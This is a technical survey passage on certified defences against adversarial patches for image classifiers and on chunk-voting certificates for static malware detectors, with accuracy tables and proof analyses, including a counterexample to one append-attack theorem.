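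A classifier that is more accurate on narrow strips raises both clean and certified accuracy without any change to the proof. Levine and Feizi used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods and process blanked pixels like any others. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) replaced them with vision transformers, which cut the image into small squares, called tokens, and let every token exchange information with every other. Vision transformers can also skip entirely blank tokens, so the computation for each strip depends on the size of the strip and not on the size of the whole image.

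Against a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of an ImageNet picture, a smoothed ResNet-50 had 18.3% certified accuracy. A transformer of similar size had 31.6%, and its clean accuracy was 12 points higher. Part of this gap came from training the ResNet on strips 19 pixels wide. When Salman and colleagues trained it on strips 37 pixels wide, its certified accuracy rose to 27%, still below the transformer's.

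Speed was the other obstacle, since smoothing classifies an ImageNet image once for each of its 224 columns. For a batch of 1,024 images, Salman and colleagues measured 0.67 seconds for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 149.5 seconds for the smoothed one. Their largest transformer, ViT-B, took 31.5 seconds. Using only every tenth column cut ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds and lowered its certified accuracy from 38.3% to 36.9%.

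Skipping columns lowers certified accuracy only slightly because it reduces the vote budget by almost the same proportion as the number of votes. If the starting positions are evenly spaced $t$ pixels apart, a patch touches at most $\lceil (m+s-1)/t \rceil$ columns. (The paper's appendix omits the column width from this formula, but its results fit the version here.) Rounding up makes the certificate coarser. With $t = 10$, patches covering 1% and 2% of the image both touch at most five columns, so certified accuracy was 36.9% for both.

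Blocks remained worse than columns at this scale. Counting every block's vote takes 50,176 runs per image. Even after Salman and colleagues searched over block sizes and spacings, the largest model certified up to 5 percentage points fewer images with blocks than with columns.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, improved the training. Their network first sees about 60% of each image and learns to reconstruct the whole while also classifying it. In the next stage it sees 30% and reconstructs a region of 60% around it, and in the last stage it sees only the narrow strip. They also restricted the exchange of information to tokens in the same strip, so that one run of the network can process several strips. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues list two further smoothing methods, ViP and VOT, in their 2026 comparison. The table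 shows results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image:

| Smoothed model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 19-pixel columns (Salman and colleagues) | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-B, 19-pixel columns (Salman and colleagues) | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViT-B, 37-pixel columns (Salman and colleagues) | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| ViP | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| ViT-B, staged training (Chen and colleagues) | 78.6% | 41.7% |

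Certified accuracy has changed little since 2022. In the 2026 comparison, the best masking method, which blanks a small region of the image instead of nearly all of it, reached 53.4% certified and 81.4% clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues reported 76.4% certified and 93.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 4-by-4-pixel patch.

Unlike standard masking, smoothing can still certify an image after a patch has fooled the underlying model. An attack can reduce the winner's lead by at most $2\Delta$, so if the lead on the clean image exceeds $4\Delta$, every patched version still has a lead of more than $2\Delta$ and is certified too. With 19-pixel columns and a 32-pixel patch, the lead would have to exceed 200 of 224 votes. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, VOT certified 41.2% of clean images at this patch size, but it certified both the clean image and all its patched versions in only 12.1% of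 cases. For a 16-pixel patch, the figures were 50.9% and 30.5%.

### Where the guarantee ends

The certifier can calculate the largest patch size a certificate covers after the vote, because that size is not built into the trained model. With 19-pixel columns, a lead of 150 votes certifies any patch up to 56 pixels wide. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi found that the best column width did not depend on the patch size, so one model can be used for a range of sizes.

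The shape of the patch matters as well as its area. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that column smoothing does badly against short, wide patches, and argues that attackers have no reason to prefer squares. On a CIFAR-10 image, a 24-pixel patch touches 4 of the 32 columns of width 4 if it is a vertical line, but 27 if it is a horizontal line. With 27 columns touched, even a unanimous vote gives no certificate. Blocks are less sensitive to shape. A block of 12 by 12 pixels touches the horizontal line in 37.5% of its positions and a 5-by-5 square in 25%. The figures for columns against square patches are therefore too optimistic when the attacker can choose the shape.

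With several patches, the numbers of columns that each can touch add up. Two patches, each covering 1% of an ImageNet picture, can touch 82 of the 224 columns of width 19, so the winning class needs a lead of about 165 votes. Four such patches can touch 164 columns, which makes certification impossible. Two patches of 48 by 48 pixels can touch 132 columns, and Zhou and colleagues report that VOT certifies no images against two patches of that size.

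In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) tested smoothed models on images with one to four patches in the corners. Accuracy fell significantly as patches were added, including for the models of Salman and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues. Corners are a mild case for column smoothing, because the top and bottom patches share columns. Khanal and colleagues add a filter that smooths out suspicious regions before the image is cut into pieces, and they measured 46.3% empirical accuracy against one attack with four patches of 1% each. Because the filter can use attention weights computed from the whole image, a patch could influence pieces that do not contain it, and the counting proof would no longer apply as it stands.

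A change spread over the whole image touches every piece, so the theorem gives no guarantee against it. Levine and Feizi tested whether column smoothing makes a model unusually weak against such attacks by letting an attacker change every pixel slightly in 500 CIFAR-10 images. The smoothed model was less accurate under this attack than an undefended one, but not dramatically.

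## Other deterministic certificates against image patches

Column smoothing shows the network only a narrow strip of the image at a time, which greatly reduces accuracy. Other methods give an exact certificate against a patch by bounding its effect on every neuron, limiting how much any small region can add to the answer, or covering the patch with a mask.

### Bounds on every neuron

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, built the first certificate against patches. They take one patch position at a time. A pixel under the patch may have any value from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its known value, so each pixel has a lower and an upper bound. Interval bound propagation carries these bounds through the network layer by layer. If the inputs of a linear layer lie between $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$, its outputs lie within

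$$W\,\frac{\overline{z}+\underline{z}}{2} + b \;\pm\; |W|\,\frac{\overline{z}-\underline{z}}{2},$$

where $W$ holds the layer's weights, $|W|$ their absolute values and $b$ its offsets. For example, suppose a neuron computes $2u - v$, where $u$ is a visible pixel with value 0.6 and $v$ is under the patch. Its output lies between 0.2 and 1.2. Common activation functions never decrease, so applying them to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. The prediction has a certificate for this position if the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

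The intervals are usually wider than they need to be. Suppose two neurons both copy $v$, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the neurons as if they varied independently. This excess width accumulates from layer to layer. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks on worst-case margins instead of ordinary scores, which keeps the intervals narrow but limits what the network can learn. Their largest network correctly classifies about 89% of CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training, but only 47.8% after training against 5-by-5 patches.

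The number of patch positions is the other obstacle. An $n$-by-$n$ patch fits into an $m$-by-$m$ image in $(m-n+1)^2$ places, each requiring its own pass through the network. A 5-by-5 patch on CIFAR-10 requires 784 passes, and a 32-by-32 patch on a 224-by-224 image requires 37,249. Certification requires these passes once per image, but training repeats them for every image in every round. On small CIFAR-10 networks, training on all positions took about 46 hours and gave 22.0% certified accuracy, while training on ten random positions per image took under an hour and gave 18.6%. Chiang and colleagues could train their largest network only with this kind of shortcut, because training on all positions would have taken almost 15 days.

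The bounds have some advantages over column smoothing, which is weak against long horizontal patches. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 29.0% against a 25-pixel straight line and 30.3% against the square, although training used only squares. On handwritten digits, however, certified accuracy fell from 59.7% against the square to 32.4% against the line.

Bound propagation also covers an attacker who may change any $k$ pixels, adjacent or not. Such an attacker can change a first-layer neuron by at most the sum of its $k$ largest absolute weights. For ten pixels, bound propagation reached 86.8% certified accuracy on MNIST, compared with 29.2% for Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation. On CIFAR-10, randomized ablation did better, with 45.0% compared with 25.6%.

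### Small windows with limited influence

A BagNet is a convolutional network that scores many small windows of the image separately and then adds up the scores. Each window is the receptive field of its score. If the windows are 17 pixels wide and start every 8 pixels, a 224-pixel image has 26 by 26, or 676, windows. By the same counting as for columns, a 32-pixel patch touches at most $\lceil (32+17-1)/8 \rceil = 6$ windows in each direction, so it can corrupt at most 36 scores, about 5% of the total. With 19-pixel columns, the same patch touches 22% of the votes.

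Even if a patch corrupts only a few window scores, one enormous score could outweigh all the others. Clipped BagNet, a 2020 method by Zhang and colleagues, therefore limits each score to a fixed range. If the range is 0 to 1, the patch can change each class's total by at most 36 points. As in column smoothing, a lead of more than twice that certifies the prediction.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues) removes evidence instead of capping it. Scores are never negative, and for each class the defence discards the block of windows with the most evidence. In the example above, a block is 6 by 6 windows.

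Suppose the image shows a dog and the attacker fills the patch with evidence for "cat". The defence discards a block with at least as much cat evidence as the block under the patch, so the remaining cat total is no larger than the cat evidence outside the patch, which the attacker cannot change. The dog total may lose one block to the attacker and another to the defence. The prediction "dog" is certified if, at every patch position, the dog evidence left after both losses exceeds the evidence outside the patch for every other class.

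BagCert, the method in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, takes a majority vote over small windows. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, compared these methods on ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 12 ms |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | about 14 ms |
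| PatchGuard with a BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| Column smoothing (2020 version) | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| PatchGuard with column smoothing | 43.6% | 15.7% | 4,918 ms |

Window methods are fast because a single run of the network produces all the scores. Their accuracy is low because the network scores each window without evidence from distant parts of the image. None of them exceeded about 55% clean accuracy at a time when ordinary networks reached 80% to 90%, and certified accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy.

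### Covering the patch with a mask

PatchCleanser leaves most of the image visible and works with any classifier. It uses a set of square masks chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it. Masks placed every $s$ pixels in each direction guarantee this for a patch of width $p$ if they are at least $p+s-1$ pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, a spacing of 33 pixels gives six positions in each direction, so the set has 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, each hiding about 8% of the image.

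The classification takes up to two rounds:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, find the most common answer. For each mask that gave a different answer, keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all these two-mask answers match the answer under the first mask alone, return it.
3. If no answer passes this test, return the most common answer from the first round.

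An image is certified if the classifier predicts the correct label $y$ on the clean image under every pair of masks. A mask can be paired with itself, so this condition also covers single masks.

To see why this is enough, suppose an attacker adds a patch and let $M$ be a mask that covers it. With $M$ in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the answer is $y$ whatever second mask is added. There are three ways for the method to return an answer:

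- If all first-round answers agree, they agree on $y$, because the answer under $M$ is $y$.
- If a mask that disagreed with the majority passes the second round, its answer matches the answer with $M$ added, which is $y$.
- If no mask passes and the method returns the most common answer, that answer is $y$. Otherwise $M$ would have been one of the disagreeing masks. All its two-mask answers are $y$, so it would have passed.

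PatchCleanser's proof does not depend on the size of the majority. The method returns the right answer even if an attacker fools every masked copy except one, whereas a voting method would fail with far fewer copies fooled.

### How many runs the masks take

Thirty-six masks form 630 pairs, so certifying an image takes 666 classifier runs, one for each mask and each pair. Classifying an image takes 36 runs if all the answers agree. Each mask with a disagreeing answer requires up to 35 more, and the total never exceeds 666.

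Xiang and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation. It takes two masks that give different answers, applies them together, and drops the one whose own answer differs from the combined result. It repeats this until all the remaining masks give the same answer. The mask that covers the patch is never dropped, so the same certificate holds. This version needs at most 71 runs, but it makes more mistakes on clean images that have no certificate.

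With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. The unprotected transformer had 84.8% clean accuracy. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 17 for the transformer alone. Using only four masks reduced the time to 79 milliseconds, but those masks have to be much larger, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

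Tests with actual attacks were consistent with the certificate. On 1,000 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 63.6%. Accuracy under attack was 77.2% when the attack ran for 100 steps at one random location, and 69.9% with 200 steps at ten locations.

A masking defence has to fix the largest patch size before it classifies anything, because its guarantee fails if no mask covers the whole patch. After the vote, column smoothing can calculate the largest patch size it certifies. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun et al., 2025) describes certified defences for object detectors as also needing the patch size in advance, along with the number of patches. Overestimating the size is fairly safe. With masks built for four times the true patch area, PatchCleanser's transformer still had higher clean accuracy than all the earlier methods.

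Masks of other shapes extend the guarantee to patches of other shapes. Six rectangular mask shapes, from 5 by 224 to 224 by 5 pixels, are enough to cover every rectangular patch with up to 1% of the image's pixels. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these patches, compared with 68.2% against only a square patch with 1% of the pixels.

Against two patches, the defence has to hide both at once, so certification requires the classifier to give the right answer under every combination of four masks. A grid of 36 masks has 66,711 different combinations of up to four. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square.

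### Recovery and detection

PatchCleanser offers certified recovery, meaning the defence returns the right answer despite the patch. Certified detection guarantees only that the defence returns the right answer or raises an alarm.

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) certifies detection for vision transformers. It removes an image region by stopping the other tokens from drawing information from it. The network classifies the image once for each region that might contain the patch, with that region removed. If every answer matches the ordinary prediction, the system accepts that prediction. Otherwise, it warns the user. With 16-pixel tokens, a 32-pixel patch touches at most three tokens in each direction, so 144 regions of three by three tokens would cover every position.

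Suppose all these runs give the right answer on the clean image. After an attack, at least one run excludes the patch and still gives the right answer. If all the other runs agree with it, the accepted answer is right; otherwise, the system issues the warning. A single round is enough because the system doesn't have to determine which answer is right.

PatchCensor needs no extra training and certified 67.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its clean accuracy of 81.8% matches the unprotected transformer's because the network's ordinary answer is counted even when the system raises a warning. The 14.7-point gap between clean and certified accuracy is the share of clean images that the network labels correctly but that would still trigger a warning.

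The guarantee holds for any patch content, so it also covers harmless defects such as a blurred spot on a camera lens. Huang, Ma and Li argue that a warning is more useful than an unreliable answer, for example when a system assists a human driver. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can trigger the warning every time, which is a serious problem for a driverless car. Zhou, Wang and colleagues likewise note that detection systems often have to use their fallback.

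Certified accuracy is usually higher for detection than for recovery because the condition is weaker. With 36 masks, the classifier has to be right on 36 masked images for detection and 666 for recovery. Xiang and colleagues tested Minority Reports, an earlier detection method by McCoyd and colleagues, with the same masks and transformer as PatchCleanser. It certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 62.1% for recovery. When they tuned it to PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%, it also certified only about 60%.

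### CertMask and the best ImageNet figures

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two rounds with one. It arranges smaller masks so that $k$ of them cover any possible patch, with $k = 6$ in the main experiments, and classifies the image once under each mask. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, CertMask returns that label. If no label does, it returns the most common one. The idea is that the $k$ masks over the patch give the right answer while the patch fools the classifier under all the others.

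CertMask's number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, not its square, but it needs many more masks than PatchCleanser. For a 2% patch, its formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 runs, compared with at most 666 for PatchCleanser. The image is easier to classify under a CertMask mask, which is 48 pixels wide and hides about 5% of the image, than under two PatchCleanser masks, which can hide 16%.

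CertMask reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a vision transformer, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser. But its four theorems concern only how many masks are needed to cover a patch. They don't show that the counting rule returns the right label, and an attacker can make it return the wrong one. Suppose the image shows a dog, and the patch makes the classifier label 1,169 of the 1,176 masked copies "cat" and the other seven "dog". Neither label appears exactly six times, so the rule returns "cat".

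No other counting rule would solve the problem. Suppose the classifier predicts "dog" under the six masks that cover the top left corner and "cat" under all the others. The image may show a dog with a patch in the top left corner, or a cat with a patch in the bottom right corner that makes the classifier predict "dog" whenever a mask covers the top left. The predictions are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only single-mask predictions is wrong in one of them.

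PatchCleanser distinguishes the two cases by adding a second mask. When the masks cover both corners, the prediction is "dog" in one case and "cat" in the other.

A single round can prove only detection, so the 75.5% should not be compared with recovery results. It is close to the 74.3% for Minority Reports. Among the ImageNet results that Lyu and colleagues list for recovery against a 2% patch, the highest besides their own is 64.9%, with 82.4% clean accuracy. It comes from MSGreedyCutout, which trains a transformer on images with parts blanked out.

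This kind of training can raise certified accuracy. PatchCleanser's ResNet certified 53.0% of ImageNet images when trained with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training images, and 41.6% without it.

### Traffic signs

A mask can also hide the object itself. PatchCleanser certified every test image in some ImageNet classes, such as hamsters, but only 4% of images labelled "screen". Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found a more extreme case. They tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image and the usual 36 masks:

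| Classifier | Training | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| Small convolutional network | Mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% |

A sign's meaning usually depends on a small symbol in the middle. In the small network, a single mask near the edge gave an error rate of about 3%, but each of the four central masks gave 50% to 59%. A certificate requires the right answer under all 666 mask combinations, so one error under a central mask rules it out. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits hidden, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

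Mask-aware training covers parts of every training image with random pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing central masks more often. It doesn't change the defence, so PatchCleanser's proof still applies.

The gain over PatchCleanser as its designers use it is probably smaller, because they normally train with Cutout and the baseline here was trained without masks. In their tests on photographs of house numbers, where classification also depends on a few digits, Cutout raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%. Saxena and colleagues don't measure how much their method adds to Cutout.

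They also ran an actual patch attack, under which the defence lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%. After mask-aware training, accuracy with the defence was 85.7%. The attack targeted the classifier alone, and an attacker who took the masks into account might do better.

### Images with several labels

Many images contain more than one object, so a classifier may have to give several labels. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies PatchCleanser to each. One run of the network gives predictions for all the labels, so the number of runs need not grow with the number of labels.

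The certificate counts how many labels survive an attack. A present label counts as found if it is certified and as missed otherwise. An absent label counts as a false alarm unless it is certified. These counts give lower bounds on precision (the share of reported labels that are correct) and recall (the share of present labels that the classifier reports).

Adding up the worst case for each label overstates what a single patch can do. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, an image shows a dog, a bicycle and people, and none of the three labels has a certificate. The dog and the bicycle are vulnerable to a patch in the bottom left corner, but the people only to one near the top. One patch can't cover both positions, so at least one label survives and certified recall is 1/3 instead of 0. The certifier counts the vulnerable labels at each patch position, and the largest count bounds how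 many labels one patch can remove.

Jacob and colleagues measured average precision, which combines precision and recall over all decision thresholds, for a 2% patch:

| Image set | Undefended, clean | Defended, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO (80 classes) | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| PASCAL VOC (20 classes) | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

Without the calculation by position, the certified figure on MS-COCO would be 41.8%. Objects in MS-COCO are often small, and Jacob and colleagues think the masks hide them too easily. Using 16 masks instead of 36 lowered average precision by at most two points, but the certified figure dropped almost to zero for a patch covering 32% of the image.

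## Chunk voting in malware detection, and the certificate for inserted content

Column smoothing carries over to files easily, because a file is a single row of bytes and a patch is one stretch of that row. In *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors*, Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023) split Windows programs into chunks, classified each program by a vote over its chunks, and derived certificates against patch and append attacks. Added content is harder to handle than a patch on an image, because it changes the number of votes and can shift every byte after it. In 2024, Gibert and colleagues extended the certificate to content added inside the file. In some cases the vote margin they require is a few votes too small, but this is easy to fix.

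### From columns to chunks

The detector cuts a file of $L$ bytes into $N = \lceil L/z \rceil$ non-overlapping chunks of $z$ bytes. The base classifier labels each chunk malicious or benign from that chunk alone, and the more common label becomes the verdict. A tie counts as malicious. The numbers of malicious and benign votes are $n_m$ and $n_b$.

Because the chunks don't overlap, the detector reads each byte only once. On a CPU, undefended MalConv took 0.013 seconds per file, chunk voting with 512-byte chunks took 0.054 seconds, and a vote over 20 randomly blanked copies took 0.288 seconds. On a GPU, chunk voting was almost as fast as undefended MalConv.

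In training, the base classifier sees one chunk of each file, labelled as the whole file is. Chunks of ordinary material in a malicious program, such as library code and icons, are therefore labelled malicious too. This makes the classifier less accurate on single chunks than a network that reads whole files, but voting recovers most of the lost accuracy. Gibert and colleagues trained on the older part of BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020, and tested on the newest part, using only files of up to one megabyte. MalConv's clean accuracy was 97.0% without a defence and 96.1% with 512-byte chunks. Larger chunks gave between 92.9% and 96.2%, with no steady trend.

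A patch of $p$ bytes touches at most

$$\Delta = \left\lceil \frac{p}{z} \right\rceil + 1$$

chunks. With $z = 512$, a patch of 1,000 bytes that starts on the last byte of a chunk changes that byte, all of the next chunk and 487 bytes of a third. The formula is one too high when $p$ is one more than a multiple of $z$, which makes the certificate slightly weaker but never wrong. By the argument for image columns, a malicious verdict is safe if $n_m \ge n_b + 2\Delta$. A benign verdict needs one more vote because it loses ties.

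A file of 1,000,000 bytes has 1,954 chunks of 512 bytes, and a patch of 10,000 bytes touches at most 21 of them. Certifying a malicious verdict therefore requires a lead of 42 votes, which means 998 votes, or 51.1% of the total. Independent deletion could certify this file against a 10,000-byte payload only if an average copy kept at most 69 scattered bytes, whereas each chunk keeps 512 adjacent bytes.

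Chunk voting also avoids one weakness of column smoothing. A long, thin patch can touch most columns of an image, but the number of chunks a patch in a file can touch is limited by its length. These limits add up over several patches, so twenty separate 300-byte patches could touch 40 chunks of 512 bytes. If the patches fill the unused gaps at the ends of sections, they usually touch only 20, because sections normally occupy whole 512-byte units on disk and each gap therefore lies inside a single chunk. The certificate does not cover an attacker who rewrites instructions throughout the program, since those changes can touch every chunk.

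### Votes that change and votes that arrive

As with image columns, overwriting a chunk can lower the lead by two votes. Inserting a chunk at a chunk boundary adds at most one benign vote and doesn't change the existing votes, so it lowers the lead by at most one.

Content added anywhere else can change far more votes. One byte inserted after the headers shifts everything that follows, which changes every later chunk and, in the worst case, all their votes.

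Gibert and colleagues solve this by padding the file before cutting it into chunks. The detector adds zero bytes to the headers and to each section until each fills a whole number of chunks. With $z = 2{,}048$, a section of 5,120 bytes grows to 6,144 bytes, or three chunks. A new section added by an attacker then fills its own chunks. The old sections move to later positions but still divide into the same chunks, and the vote ignores chunk order, so the move has no effect.

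With 512-byte chunks, the padding rarely does anything, because ordinary sections already fit them. It matters for chunks of 1,024 bytes or more.

The guarantee covers content added in a new section, between sections, at the end of an existing section or in the overlay. It does not cover a byte inserted in the middle of a section, because that still shifts the rest of the section. RS-Del covers insertion at any position, but its certificates cover only a few hundred bytes. The chunk-voting guarantee also assumes that the detector still finds the original section boundaries after the attack, but the detector reads them from a section table that the attacker can edit.

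### The append condition is one vote short

For added content, the theorem of Gibert and colleagues requires a smaller lead than for a patch:

$$n_m \ge n_b + \left\lceil \frac{p}{z} \right\rceil + 1.$$

The first term counts the new chunks. The extra 1 counts the last chunk of the original file, which the payload fills if it is partly empty. But that chunk already had a vote, and if its vote flips, the lead falls by two.

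Suppose $z = 512$ and an attacker adds a 1,000-byte payload to a file with one free byte in its last chunk. The first payload byte fills the free space and may flip that chunk's vote. The other 999 bytes make two new chunks. The lead can fall by $2 + 2 = 4$, but the theorem requires a lead of only $2 + 1 = 3$.

A 2,559-byte file, with four full chunks and a fifth of 511 bytes, gives a counterexample. Suppose the chunks vote 4 to 1 for malicious, with the fifth chunk in the majority. The lead is 3, so the theorem certifies the verdict. The attack changes the fifth chunk's vote to benign, which makes the count 3 to 2, and adds two chunks that also vote benign, which makes it 3 to 4. The detector now classifies the file as benign.

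With a payload of this size, the same gap appears when the last chunk has 1 to 487 free bytes. The lead falls by only 2 if that chunk has no free bytes, and by 3 if it has 488 or more.

The proof first shows that neither vote count can change by more than $\Delta$. This is correct, but it supports only the patch condition, which requires a lead of $2\Delta$. The proof then replaces $2\Delta$ with $\Delta$ without recounting the votes. Counting each side separately gives the correct condition. The malicious side loses at most one vote and the benign side gains at most $\lceil p/z \rceil + 1$, so a lead of $\lceil p/z \rceil + 2$ is enough for an append.

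Padding closes this gap only when the payload starts in a fresh chunk. That happens when the attacker adds a whole new section, or appends to a file that had no overlay. Two cases remain:

- A file may already have an overlay, such as an installer's compressed data. The overlay can end at any byte, and the padding step applies only to headers and sections.
- With chunks larger than 512 bytes, a section may end partway through a chunk. If $z = 1{,}024$, a section of 1,536 bytes gets 512 bytes of padding. An attacker who extends the section by 1,024 bytes replaces the padding and fills one new chunk. The lead can fall by 3, and the theorem requires 2.

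### A new section also changes the headers

The theorem assumes that the attacked file differs from the original only in the payload. Content in the overlay can meet this assumption, because the loader ignores the overlay and no header field has to record it. Adding a new section violates the assumption because the header must also change to record the section.

According to Microsoft's *IMAGE_FILE_HEADER structure (winnt.h)*, the file header stores the number of sections, which gives the size of the section table that follows. Adding a section raises this number and adds a 40-byte entry to the table. Microsoft also lists a field for the program's total size in memory, and this value normally grows too. Extending a section changes its recorded size, and inserting content before a section changes that section's recorded position.

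All these fields lie in chunks that already had a vote. With 512-byte chunks, the fields can be spread over two chunks. If a 32-bit program's main header starts at byte 256, the section count is at byte 262, in the first chunk. The section table usually starts at byte 504, so a new entry at its end lies in the second chunk. With 4,096-byte chunks, the headers usually fit into one chunk.

For a payload of 1,000 bytes and $z = 512$, where the theorem requires a lead of 3, the lead can fall by these amounts:

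| Where the content goes | Old chunks changed | New chunks | Largest fall in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay, starting on a chunk boundary | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Overlay, with one free byte in the last chunk | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| New section, header changes in one chunk | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| New section, header changes in two chunks | 2 | 2 | 6 |

If $h$ is the number of header chunks that can change, a lead of $\lceil p/z \rceil + 2 + 2h$ covers every row. If the section table outgrows its space, the headers gain another chunk, which raises the required lead by one vote. For the million-byte file and a 10,000-byte payload, the required lead rises from 21 votes to 26 out of 1,954. The increase is proportionally larger for a small file. With 20 chunks and 1,000 added bytes, the required lead rises from 3 to 8, so certification needs 14 malicious votes instead of 12.

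Attacks that add many sections are less of a problem for the original condition. The sections' budgets add up, and each new section brings one spare vote because it starts in a fresh chunk. Ten new sections bring ten spare votes, and the header changes use up fewer than ten because the new table entries total only 400 bytes.

### How much of the file an attacker must write

Gibert and colleagues measured certified accuracy for payloads sized as a share of each file. These are the figures for MalConv with 512-byte chunks, in percent:

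| Payload, as a share of the file | Patch | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4 | 95.8 |
| 10% | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| 20% | 88.2 | 93.7 |
| 30% | 80.5 | 91.6 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 88.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 85.6 |
| 70% | 0 | 76.8 |
| 90% | 0 | 43.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The values in the insertion column are calculated with the theorem's condition, so they are too high for attacks that extend an overlay or add a single section. The difference is probably small, because it affects only files whose lead is within a few votes of the threshold.

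Certifying a file against a patch that covers a share $s$ of it requires about $\tfrac12 + s$ of the votes, while certifying against an insertion of the same size requires about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{s}{2}$. An insertion should therefore be as hard to certify against as a patch of half its size. Measured certified accuracy was consistent with this, at 85.2% for a 25% patch and 85.6% for a 50% insertion, and 40.3% for a 45% patch and 43.1% for a 90% insertion.

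A certificate against a 45% patch requires about 95% of the chunks to vote for the right answer, and 40% of the test files met that condition. In those files, the network correctly classified nearly every 512-byte chunk. This is surprising for malware, where one might expect most of the content to look ordinary. The network may rely on something that runs through the whole file, such as compression that hides the code, or on differences between the sources of the harmless and malicious files. Either would produce large certificates on BODMAS, but a network that relies on source differences could make more errors on other files.

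Certified accuracy falls when chunks are much larger. With 4,096-byte chunks, MalConv's certified accuracy was 79.5% for a 25% patch and 25.3% for a 45% patch. The main reason is that small files have too few votes. The formula counts at least two chunks as affected by any patch, which requires a lead of four votes, but a 10,000-byte file has only three chunks and so three votes. No file of 12,288 bytes or less can get a certificate against a patch at this chunk size. With 512-byte chunks, the limit is 1,536 bytes.

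MalConvGCT with 1,024-byte chunks had the highest certified accuracy against the largest payloads, at 42.4% for a 45% patch and 48.0% for a 90% insertion. For the same network with 4,096-byte chunks, the paper lists 93.3% clean accuracy but 95.1% certified accuracy against a 1% insertion. These two figures cannot both be right as listed, because certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same files.

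### Why a majority vote fails when the payload matches the file

Certified accuracy against insertion reaches zero for every network and chunk size tested when the payload is as long as the file (100%). Such a payload adds $N$ chunks to a file of $N$ chunks, so the theorem requires a lead of $N + 1$, but the lead can be at most $N$.

A better proof could not extend the certificate past this point, because a successful attack always exists just beyond it. Suppose the detector classifies at least one file as benign, as any useful detector must.

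1. A benign verdict requires at least one benign vote, so there is some chunk $c$ that the base classifier labels benign.
2. A malicious file with $N$ chunks has at most $N$ malicious votes.
3. If the payload consists of $N + 1$ copies of $c$, starting on a chunk boundary, the base classifier labels every copy benign. The benign side has at least $N + 1$ votes and wins.

This payload is less than two chunks longer than the file. For the million-byte file and 512-byte chunks, it is 1,000,960 bytes. The argument applies to every base classifier, so better training cannot change the result.

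Payloads of this size are realistic. In RS-Del's tests, the GAMMA attack added a median of 2.1 megabytes, while the typical file in one of the two datasets was about a quarter of a megabyte. Gibert and colleagues found that detection fell sharply once an attacker added as much benign content as the file already contained. They point out that chunk voting still forces attackers to add more content, since a few hundred bytes can be enough to evade an undefended detector.

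Requiring fewer malicious votes moves the limit. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when a share $\eta$ of the chunks look malicious. If all $N$ chunks of a file vote malicious, the alarm survives as long as the number of added chunks is at most

$$N\,\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

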